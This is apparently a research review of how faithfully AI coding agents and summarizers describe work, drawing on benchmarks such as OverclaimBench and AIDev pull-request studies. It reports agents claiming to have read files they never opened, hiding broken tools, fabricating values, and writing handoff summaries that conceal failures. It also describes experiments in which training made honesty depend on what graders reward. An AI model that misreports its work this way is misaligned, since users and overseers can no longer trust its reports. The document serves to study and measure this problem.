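Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. The plan is read, write, execute; the log is read, read, write; and the report is write, execute. The plan contains both of the report's actions in order and the log contains only one, so repair is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

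In the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, the median repair score was zero, but the score rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). When agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work they did.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair cannot be positive. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence times the plan's length divided by the report's length. Because this limit rises with divergence, there would be some correlation even if the reports had no connection with the plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for sequence length, and the effect hardly shrank, but that does not remove the limit. Swapping reports between sessions and recalculating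 the scores would show how much of the correlation is an artefact.

If the drift is real, withholding the plan from the summarizer should prevent this error. A summarizer that receives the agent's messages, as Entire's does, could still make it.

### Pull-request descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. They scored each one with a formula:

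score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file-type term measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed, and the task-type term measures whether the description's wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". In total, 406 pull requests (1.7 per cent) scored below 0.61, the threshold for high inconsistency. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for the agent Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot.

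Two of the authors labelled 600 pull requests by hand to choose the threshold. The formula flagged 55 per cent of the ones they considered misaligned, and 74 per cent of all the pull requests it flagged were misaligned.

The team also classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly misaligned. The most common fault, at 45.4 per cent, was describing changes that the code did not contain. Another 22.0 per cent understated the scope of the change, and 18.8 per cent were placeholders or boilerplate. These percentages are shares of the 432 misaligned descriptions, not of all agent pull requests.

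Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some of the missing changes may therefore come from descriptions that the agent wrote when starting work and never updated.

Developers write misleading descriptions too, and two studies of AIDev compare them with agents. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, sampled 647 agent and 571 human pull requests. They had a model generate a commit message from each diff and measured its similarity to the author's own message. Agents scored slightly higher than humans (median 0.72 against 0.68). The researchers treated the generated message as the standard, although it is itself a summary of a change record and may contain errors. They also compared pull-request descriptions with commit messages, and there agents scored slightly lower (0.86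 against 0.88). This second comparison cannot detect a false claim that an agent made in both the description and the commit message.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 human ones. The agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs on every measure, with mean similarity on one measure of 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people. But the sample excludes many of the worst descriptions because it includes only merged pull requests. In Gong and colleagues' data, reviewers accepted 28.3 per cent of the pull requests whose descriptions were highly inconsistent with the code changes and 80.0 per cent of the rest.

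Similarity is also a poor test of whether a description is true. For the newsletter change, "leaves out unsubscribed customers" and "leaves out subscribed customers" would probably get almost the same score, although one describes the opposite of what the code does. Neither study shows whether agents make false claims more often than developers do.

### Reconciling 37 per cent with 1.7 per cent

The results of Yang and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues look contradictory, but they measure different things:

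| | Yang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One report on work in a session | The title and description of one pull request |
| Record | Earlier conversation and tool records | The diff |
| Who judged | Two authors | A formula, calibrated on hand-labelled examples |
| Threshold | At least one unfaithful claim | A low overall score, with partial mismatches counted as aligned |
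| Kind of claim | Actions, results, completeness and causes | Amount of change, file types and task type |

A description that fails completely on scope but is otherwise perfect still scores 0.7 and passes. The claim about the missing database tables would probably pass too, because the agent did add the calls it described. The claim "All tests pass" cannot be checked against a diff, because running tests changes no code.

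The formula's misses do not seem to explain much of the difference. If its hit rate and false-alarm rate were the same across the whole collection as in the 600 labelled cases, the corrected figure would be about 2.4 per cent. This correction is rough because the labelled cases were not a simple random sample. The agents in AIDev are also older, with pull requests dating from December 2024 to July 2025, while the SWE-chat sessions date from 2026. Neither team applied both methods to the same texts, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

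The higher figure is more relevant to record summaries. A summarizer that reads the diff should easily notice when a promised change is missing. But that check would miss many of the errors that Yang and colleagues found, because the edit exists and the agent is wrong about what it achieved.

### Why field data cannot explain the errors

These studies show what agents got wrong, but not whether training or instructions pushed them toward it. Tang and colleagues tried to assign causes but could not determine one for just under half of the inaccurate reports. Even the causes they did assign, such as acting before gathering enough information, do not distinguish errors of judgment from errors that training or instructions encouraged. An agent may stop checking too early because it misjudged the situation or because its training rewarded quick claims of success.

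Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich are also cautious about why agents' summaries drift toward their plans. They suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that the agent may use its plan as a template for the summary, but they say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The direction of the errors does not help much either, because complaints mostly reveal lenient ones. Researchers also cannot change the reward or the instructions in a finished session.

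## Controlled tests of why agents overstate their work

In an experiment, unlike in a review of finished sessions, researchers can give every agent the same task, measure what it did, and change one thing at a time. This lets them begin to test whether false self-reports are motivated errors, meaning errors whose direction comes from the writer's training or instructions. But in most experiments so far, the agents wrote about their own work, so any conclusion about summaries of change records is an inference.

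### Files the agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks that range from a security audit of 100 source files to a planning brief based on 519 documents. All the tasks are feasible, because the tools work, no files are withheld, and each collection fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

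The team ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line programs and four open-weight models in Claude Code, with 20 runs per model on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

Software measured coverage from the tool calls. A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output, so an agent that saw one line of a long file got credit for the whole file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9 per cent).

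A language model then compared the agent's report in each of these runs with the list of untouched files. In 409 of them (52.8 per cent), the agent explicitly claimed to have read files that it had never opened. In another 213 (27.5 per cent), it made no such claim but did not disclose that it had skipped files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs. In the remaining 152, the agent admitted that its review was partial. The judging model gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1 per cent of the reports, so it was consistent, though its verdicts could still be wrong.

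Claude Sonnet 5 made an explicit overclaim when it opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported reading all 240 in full. An omission can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file does not show the model its contents.

The models differed in how they misled. The percentages below are shares of each model's incomplete runs:

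| Model | Incomplete runs | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
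| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 misled at almost the same rate, about 76 per cent, but Fable nearly always made a false claim, while Grok mostly left out the gap. A test that counted only false statements would therefore make Grok look far more honest than Fable.

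A record summary would not automatically expose these gaps, because an unopened file leaves no entry in the log. The summarizer would also need the list of files the user wanted reviewed. Ordinary software can then find the gaps by comparing that list with the log.

The gaps led agents to miss more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8 per cent), but their readers knew that the review was partial.

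These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agent work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus and used large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Lapse or motive?

Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files probably doesn't explain the false claims, since they would then be most common in reviews that were nearly complete. Miscounting is also an unlikely explanation when an agent opened only one proof out of 240.

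That still does not establish a motive, because the agent may use its assignment as a template for the report. An agent assigned to review 240 proofs would then report reviewing 240, however many it opened. OverclaimBench varies neither the reward nor the incentives in the prompt, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from training that favours claims of completion.

Smyth and colleagues also describe an error that may be unrelated to the agent's own record. They gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form, adding a condition that the standard argument requires but the file lacked. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. A summarizer could make the same mistake with a diff that closely resembles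 a well-known fix.

### When subagents did the reading

In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required half of the agents to use subagents for substantial parts of the review and the other half to do all the work themselves. Subagents are separate runs that do part of a task and report back to the main agent.

| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
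| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among these | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Admissions among these | 66 (19.3%) | 12 (6.2%) |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough and reduced the number of misleading reports by about a third. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was more likely to be misleading. This does not prove that delegation made the main agents less candid, because delegation also changed which reviews were incomplete. The subagents may have finished the reading in many of the runs where the main agent would otherwise have admitted that the review was incomplete.

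The experiment shows that a report can still be misleading when its writer did not do all the work it describes. But the main agent differed from an outside summarizer because it had received the user's assignment, coordinated the work and had to deliver the finished review. Any training that favours claims of completion would therefore still apply to it.

The main agent also had weaker evidence than a record summarizer would. The researchers counted a file as touched if any subagent had read part of it, but the main agent's only evidence of that reading might be the subagent's message. If a subagent falsely claimed to have read its share, the main agent could repeat the claim with no evidence that it was false. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Giving the main agent the subagents' tool logs might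 prevent this error without retraining.

A fairer test of record summaries would give the logs to a model that had no part in the review. The delegation experiment did not include this condition.

### Tasks that could not succeed

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, irrelevant files and documents that did not exist. When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents answered without reporting the failure 62.5 per cent of the time on average, from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-K2. When the user asked for a document that did not exist online, 10 of the 11 models fabricated it in at least a quarter of the tasks without indicating that the content was invented.

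In some of the published logs, the agent's search returned "Extracted value: None" and the agent then gave a specific number. The evidence of failure was therefore in the agent's context, though its presence there does not show how the model interpreted it.

Guo and colleagues also varied the prompts for three of the models. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. Removing this requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for one model, from 95 to 72.5 per cent for another and from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for the third. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced such errors, from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent.

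These changes altered what the agent had to produce, but not how the tool failed. That is consistent with a motivated error, since requiring an answer pushes the agent to supply one. But a multiple-choice format may also leave no room to mention a broken tool, and the warning may simply have drawn the agent's attention to the failure.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) lends more support to the second possibility. When a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state reduced dishonest answers about tenfold.

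The effect of clearer signals suggests that the errors are unmotivated, but missing signals cannot explain all of Guo and colleagues' results, because their broken tools did return error messages. Guo and colleagues suggest that the overstatement comes both from training that favours complete-looking answers and from agents treating error messages as minor.

### Why the errors all point one way

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared 61 of the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

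This is probably not a coincidence. If the nine contradicted reports had been a random selection from the 61, the chance that all nine would be completion claims is:

C(40, 9) ÷ C(61, 9) ≈ 0.016

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reports from n. The builders may not have had a motive to overstate their work, because a claim that everything works is false if any part fails, while an admission of partial failure is compatible with many different records. Only a record showing the export working would contradict "the export still fails", for example. Few builders had much success to understate, since the agents they built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on new test cases. The 21 accurate admissions are therefore weak evidence that builders never understate their work.

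Some of the false claims also have ordinary explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. It may have tested the program, made one last edit and reported the earlier result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in its report that two tasks had scored zero in every round of development, although one had scored 36 and 22. That error understated its results, but the same report left out four tasks on which the delivered version had got worse.

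OverclaimBench and the tests by Guo and colleagues also cannot show whether agents overstate their work more often than they understate it, because they look only for overstatement. OverclaimBench puts any run that touched every file in the "all files touched" category, whatever the agent reported, so it would not count a needless admission of a gap as an error. Guo and colleagues define their target behaviour as a report that makes the work look more successful than it was.

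### Rewards for apparent success

Smyth and colleagues take the idea of "apparent success" from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who describes agents that oversell incomplete work. They suggest, but did not test, two ways training could produce this behaviour. If graders cannot tell whether an agent did the work, a confident false report may earn more reward than an honest report of partial work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they claimed. Training would then never have taught them the difference between finishing the work and reporting it finished, and false reports would appear only on harder tasks.

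*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of a link between reward and dishonesty. The researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run, in which a grader scored the model's outputs and training favoured the high-scoring ones. They further trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then put the copies in a situation where the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete its task.

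The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent after reading that it rewarded honesty. A version from earlier in training did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. In similar experiments on coding style, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence during training, while the effect of documents that contrasted other parties' preferences stayed about the same. This suggests that the late version was not just more suggestible in general.

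To test for motive, Højmark and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only what the model had learned about the reward. They found that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on what a model expects graders to reward. But they measured broken promises rather than false reports, and the o3 versions came from a run without safety training. The documents that taught the model about the reward may also have made honesty more salient. Both sets of documents made the early version break promises less often, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

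If rewards can teach a model to overstate its work, they might also teach it to admit failure. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's measures against deception probably explain why GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when a requested document did not exist.

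The improvement did not extend to every kind of task. In the same study, GPT-5 did not report the failure in 62.5 per cent of tasks with a broken file-reading tool. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Neither study tested the same model without the honesty training, so the training's effect is unknown. But the results suggest that a model can learn to admit one kind of failure without learning to admit others.

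### Errors that restrict the agent

Agents also write summaries for themselves. When a long task fills the context window, the software may ask the agent for a handoff summary, delete most of the earlier conversation and continue from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), Chu compared these summaries with a ledger of what the agent had permission to do.

On new tasks, more summaries contained an unsupported restriction than an unsupported permission. The rates were 1.2 and 0.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and 2.4 and 1.3 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. If training had given agents a general tendency to write whatever helps them finish, false permissions should have been more common, because a permission removes an obstacle.

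Many of the restrictions look like misreadings. In one case, the agent asked for approval to publish to the wrong place, and the system rejected the request. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing the release notes required explicit approval, although the ledger allowed it without any. Chu also found that a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval", may have encouraged such errors. Replacing it with an explanation of where approval requirements come from reduced the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent on new tasks. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

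The study contradicts the idea that agents' errors always help them finish, but it is weak evidence against the idea that training slants self-reports. The models were small, and Chu's AI readers checked only summaries that software had already flagged. Agents also write handoff summaries to instruct the next instance, whereas they write self-reports to inform a user how well the work went. An invented restriction might also benefit the agent by giving it an acceptable reason to stop.

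Handoff summaries can contain errors in the agent's favour too. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries written during reinforcement learning. Some of these summaries contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15 per cent of one model's summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's, and reported that better alignment grading lowered the rate in later runs.

### Would a summarizer inherit the slant?

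Whether a summarizer repeats the errors of agent self-reports depends on what the model learned in training. A model that has learned to present its own work as finished might not overpraise another agent's code, but it could still overstate how much of the change record it had read. OverclaimBench is good evidence of this risk because its agents were reviewing existing files rather than describing changes they had made. A summarizer that opens a large diff file by file could skip a third of the files and report that it found no problems. This error would favour the agent that made the changes, even though the summarizer had overstated only its own thoroughness.

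If the whole record fits in the prompt, software can put it there so that the summarizer doesn't leave any files unopened. The summarizer might still overlook or misread parts of the record.

A model that has learned to write what graders like could make different errors as a summarizer than as an agent. In that case, an agent and a summarizer trained by the same method would share a bias only if graders favoured the same kind of statement in both roles.

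Højmark and colleagues' method could directly test whether a summarizer's errors are motivated. Researchers could train one copy of a summarizer on documents saying that graders prefer reassuring summaries and another on documents saying that graders prefer accurate ones, then give both copies the same change records with known faults. If the first copy overlooked more faults, some of its errors would be motivated. If both overlooked the same faults, a better explanation would be that those faults are hard to see.

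## Errors models make when they describe changes made by others

A language model that had no part in a change can still describe it wrongly. Researchers have measured such errors by giving a model a diff, a piece of code or a log and checking its description against the original. A summary of a change record can add these errors even if it repeats none from the agent's self-report.

### Commit messages and review comments by small models

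The most detailed count of errors in descriptions of diffs comes from Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*. They tested CCT5 (a specialised model with 220 million parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They fine-tuned each model on diffs paired with developers' commit messages, and separately on diffs paired with reviewers' comments. Each model then wrote messages for 268 new commits and comments on 264 other changes, for a total of 1,596 texts.

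Two of the researchers labelled the texts with a decision tree:

1. Does the text convey the same thing as the one the developer or reviewer wrote? If so, it is sound.
2. If not, does it clearly conflict with the code, the task or itself? If answering would take further facts about the project, the label is "unsure".
3. If there is no conflict, is the text informative, or too generic to be useful?
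4. If there is a conflict, the text is a hallucination, and the annotator picks a type, such as a conflict with the code or faulty logic.

The figures below are percentages of each model's texts:

| | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: any hallucination | 19.5 | 21.6 | 14.2 |
| Commit messages: conflict with the code | 17.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Commit messages: unsure | 5.6 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
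| Review comments: any hallucination | 47.0 | 46.2 | 42.8 |
| Review comments: conflict with the code | 26.5 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Review comments: unsure | 22.0 | 41.3 | 43.2 |

Counting every "unsure" commit message as wrong would raise the error rates for commit messages from 14-22 per cent to 25-38 per cent. The labels are somewhat uncertain because, after two pilot rounds, the annotators' agreement on commit messages was only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to settle their differences by discussion.

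These rates are a poor guide to current models, because the models tested are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. The rates also can't be compared with the 37 per cent of agent reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, because a commit message is often a single sentence and a report contains several claims.

The first step of the tree treats the developer's message as correct, a weakness that matters more for this question. If a developer misdescribed a change and the model made the same mistake, the annotators would have labelled the model's message sound. The study therefore measures errors that the model adds, but it could miss errors that the model shares with the developer. Between 11 and 16 per cent of the commit messages passed at this step.

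One of the conflicts with the code involves Nomad, a program that schedules work across a group of servers. The model wrote "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". The change had added this line:

```
if s.config.RaftConfig.ProtocolVersion < 3 {
```

According to Liu and colleagues, the change adds support for versions below 3. The model's message gave the right number but omitted the "less than" sign. Someone running version 3 would expect a fix that the change does not contain, and someone running version 2 would not learn that the fix applies to them. The version check alone would not prove the message wrong, because it also sends version 3 down a separate path, which could contain a fix. A summarizer has to read both paths to know which one is new.

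### Did these errors have a direction?

Liu and colleagues did not record whether the errors favoured the author of the change. The Nomad message lists one fix the author did not make and leaves out another that the author did make, so it is hard to call lenient or harsh.

Some review comments criticised a change for faults it did not have. One recommended using `Trim()`, a function that removes surrounding spaces, where the new code already used it. Llama and Qwen also sometimes described or excused a change instead of reviewing it, with comments such as "This is a temporary fix". Liu and colleagues counted these as departures from the task, and they made up 17.4 per cent of Llama's comments and 15.9 per cent of Qwen's.

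Training may also have biased the generated commit messages. The instruction described Llama and Qwen as the programmer who had made the change, and the example answers were messages that authors had written about their own work. The models therefore learned to write as if they had made changes they had no part in. A summarizer trained on commit messages could pick up authors' habits this way, such as presenting what a change is meant to do as what it does.

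### Newer models

None of the 2026 studies discussed here repeats this count on commit messages written by a frontier model. Much of the other work is on building detectors. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) presents about 10,000 samples for detecting hallucinations in code summaries, and *HalluJudge* (2026) looks for ungrounded review comments in projects at the software company Atlassian.

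Before building the benchmark in *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors in code summaries. Three people checked 300 summaries of functions, 100 from each of three models, including GPT-4. Of the inconsistencies they found, 35 per cent misdescribed what the code does. Another 33 per cent were irrelevant statements or claims about purpose or use that could not be confirmed from the code. Wrong types and wrong names made up most of the rest. These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, and the functions were existing code rather than changes. The team also did not record the direction of the errors. For the benchmark, they had a model plant errors because ordinary summaries contained too few to test a detector.

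*AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested current agents on diffs, but it measured how well they grouped changes rather than how well they described them. The researchers took 800 runs of consecutive commits from Python projects and merged each run into one diff. An agent received the diff and the code from before the changes, without the commit messages, and had to sort the blocks of changed lines back into commits. The score measures how closely the agent's grouping matches the developers', with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.46, GLM-5 0.43, MiniMax-M2.5 0.31 and Kimi K2.5 0.29.

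Developers can reasonably divide the same change in several ways, so nobody should expect a score of 1. But the agents made recurring errors that would also damage a summary. They lumped together unrelated edits in the same file and separated supporting edits from the change they belonged to. A summarizer that did this might present a new test as covering the wrong fix. Such an error has no obvious direction, and Lin and colleagues did not look for one.

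They also found that a simple program for grouping edits scored 0.33 higher on artificial mixtures of commits than on real ones. Tests of summarizers on made-up diffs may also be too easy.

### From what changed to whether it is right

The newsletter diff shows what the function now does, but not whether unsubscribed customers still get mail. To judge whether the change is the right fix, a summarizer would also need to know what the user wanted and what else the change might break. A model that lacks these facts, which are outside the record, can assume what is usual for code of this kind, and that may be wrong here.

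Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the models hallucinated at least twice as often in reviews as in commit messages. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts a review as an error if it merely describes the change, even though that is what a commit message is supposed to do. Counting only conflicts with the code is fairer and gives a gap of 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. For Llama and Qwen, annotators who could see the diff labelled more than 40 per cent of the review comments "unsure" because they could not decide whether the comments were true, compared with about 16 per cent of the commit messages.

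*Between the Commits* (2026) reports a similar decline in accuracy for a more recent model. It examined what Claude told a developer while building a program whose code was written entirely by AI. Claude was right in 94.3 per cent of cases when reporting or verifying a fact, 91.1 per cent when explaining a mechanism, 89.3 per cent when diagnosing a root cause and 79.4 per cent when proposing a design fix. These figures come from a single project, and Claude was discussing its own work, so they do not give the error rates of an outside summarizer. Still, the order is what one would expect if claims become less reliable the further they go beyond the record.

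Models can misidentify even the type of change a commit makes. In *CommitSuite* (2026), four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, sorted commits into ten categories and got 54 to 64 per cent right. Extra information about the structure of the changed code helped one model slightly and made the other three slightly worse.

### What summaries leave out

Liu and colleagues' decision tree hardly counts omission as an error. A commit message that covered part of a change was labelled informative if it said nothing false, and more than 40 per cent of each model's messages got that label.

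In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) counted omissions and fabrications separately. They had Llama 3.2, another small model, summarize 80 Mozilla bug reports under three headings: how to reproduce the bug, what happens, and what should happen. The prompt forbade invention and told the model to write "Not specified" for anything the report did not explicitly state. Three annotators labelled 47.9 per cent of the summary segments incomplete and 12.3 per cent fabricated, so a count of fabrications alone would have missed about four-fifths of the problems. However, the source texts were reports written by people, not change records, and a limit of 90 or 180 tokens forced the model to leave out a good deal.

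Nirujan and colleagues did not ask whom the omissions favoured. In a change record, even omissions with no bias behind them can help the agent, because a reader who sees no mention of a failure will usually assume there was none. Suppose a log has 60 actions, two of which failed, and a summary mentions six actions picked at random. The chance that it mentions neither failure is:

(54 ÷ 60) × (53 ÷ 59) ≈ 0.81

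A competent summarizer would not pick at random. It would put the failures first, but only if it recognised them as failures.

Models can also include too much. *CommitSuite* compares three messages for one commit. The developer's message was short and precise. The one from an older automatic tool left out the reason for the change, which was to improve clarity. The language model's message was the most complete and listed every affected file and function, but on a large change such a list could make the important entry hard to find.

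### Code outside the diff

A diff normally shows only a few unchanged lines around each edit, so a summarizer often has to guess what the rest of the program does. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a review comment warned that a line would overwrite a list called `m_indirectKernelMem`. The annotators could not tell from the diff whether it was a list, because it was defined elsewhere. But they could see that the line would not overwrite it, so reading the diff correctly would have been enough to avoid that error.

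Liu and colleagues suspect that working from fragments of old and new code makes models more likely to hallucinate, but they did not test whether giving the same models more of the program reduced the errors. Bae and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a model that scores summaries rather than writes them. When they gave this automatic judge related definitions from elsewhere in the project, the average correlation between its scores and people's scores for Python summaries rose modestly, from 0.40 to 0.46.

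Current agents can open other files, which should help with definitions but will not provide facts that no file contains, such as whether anyone has deployed the change.

### Long logs

*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) is the closest test of current models on long logs. Its 90 tasks start from public reports of real system failures. For each task, language models built a description of the failing system and a program that generated a matching log, averaging about 56,000 entries. The model under test had to work out the system's structure, describe the failure phase by phase and diagnose the cause, citing evidence. Another model then scored its summary against a reference answer.

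Among the 14 models, frontier models generally produced good summaries but were expensive and slow, and open-weight models did much worse. The best models reconstructed the overall incident well but were weaker at describing in detail how it developed and at supporting their claims with evidence.

This may be consistent with the previous studies, where broader claims were riskier, because the outline of an outage may show up in thousands of log lines, while a particular detail may depend on one. A summarizer of a long agent session might likewise get "reworked the billing code and ran the tests" right but miss the single command that deleted a table. That is an inference, since these were system logs, not records of an agent's work.

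*SLS-Bench* also cannot show whether models lean toward reporting too many faults or too few. Every log contains a failure and every task is to find its cause, so a model that always suspected a fault would not score lower for it. Many agent logs, by contrast, record successful work, and the summarizer has to tell which ones do.

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, concludes that the most effective systems first select and group the relevant log entries, then have a model summarize those instead of the raw logs. This shortens the input, but the selection step can drop the entries that record a failure before the model writes the summary.

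Another difficulty is that logs record changes rather than states. If an agent raises a time limit, runs a script that may reset it and then edits it again, the reader has to follow every step to know the final value. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, argues that today's language models cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of such changes, because a model with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of dependent steps in one pass. His tests used artificial programs and mazes. Models that write out intermediate steps can get further, as he partly concedes. For files, it is easier to read the final diff, which already gives the end state.

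None of these studies counted errors in summaries of an agent's tool-call log. Xu and colleagues came closest in their experiment with coding agents, described earlier, but they scored answers to questions rather than false statements in a summary.

### Counting errors in long summaries

A long summary can contain an error even when each sentence is very likely to be accurate. If each sentence is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, a 20-sentence summary has a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, of being entirely right, so about one in three would contain an error. *Between the Commits* shows the same effect in real responses. Claude's accuracy on factual matters was above 94 per cent, yet roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. A low error rate on short commit messages is therefore weak evidence that a page-long account of a session is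 free of errors.

Human checkers also miss errors in longer texts, where a label for a whole summary can hide one unfaithful sentence among many faithful ones. *Averaging Bias* (2026) re-examined document summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five judging models had all flagged the same sentence as unfaithful. The re-examination suggested that the models were right more often than the original human labels implied.

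Using models instead of people as judges does not remove the problem. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which studied short highlights drawn from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some judging models systematically marked too many errors and others too few. Similar biases could affect any benchmark that uses a model as judge, including *SLS-Bench*. Neither of these two studies concerns change records. They describe biases in the judges rather than the summarizers, so they bear on how far to trust a measured error rate.

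### Names and comments

The studies that come closest to finding a direction are experiments that rename a function's variables. Renaming doesn't change what the function does, so if a model's description changes, the names influenced it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give a clear example. They asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

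```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With a `min` of 2 and a `max` of 10, the code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma misstated this range, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it did so in one answer out of 30, which shows that the original names caused the error by suggesting a random number between `min` and `max`. The error is lenient, because Gemma described the function the programmer apparently meant to write. The case came from a search for surprising behaviour, so 26 in 30 is not a typical error rate.

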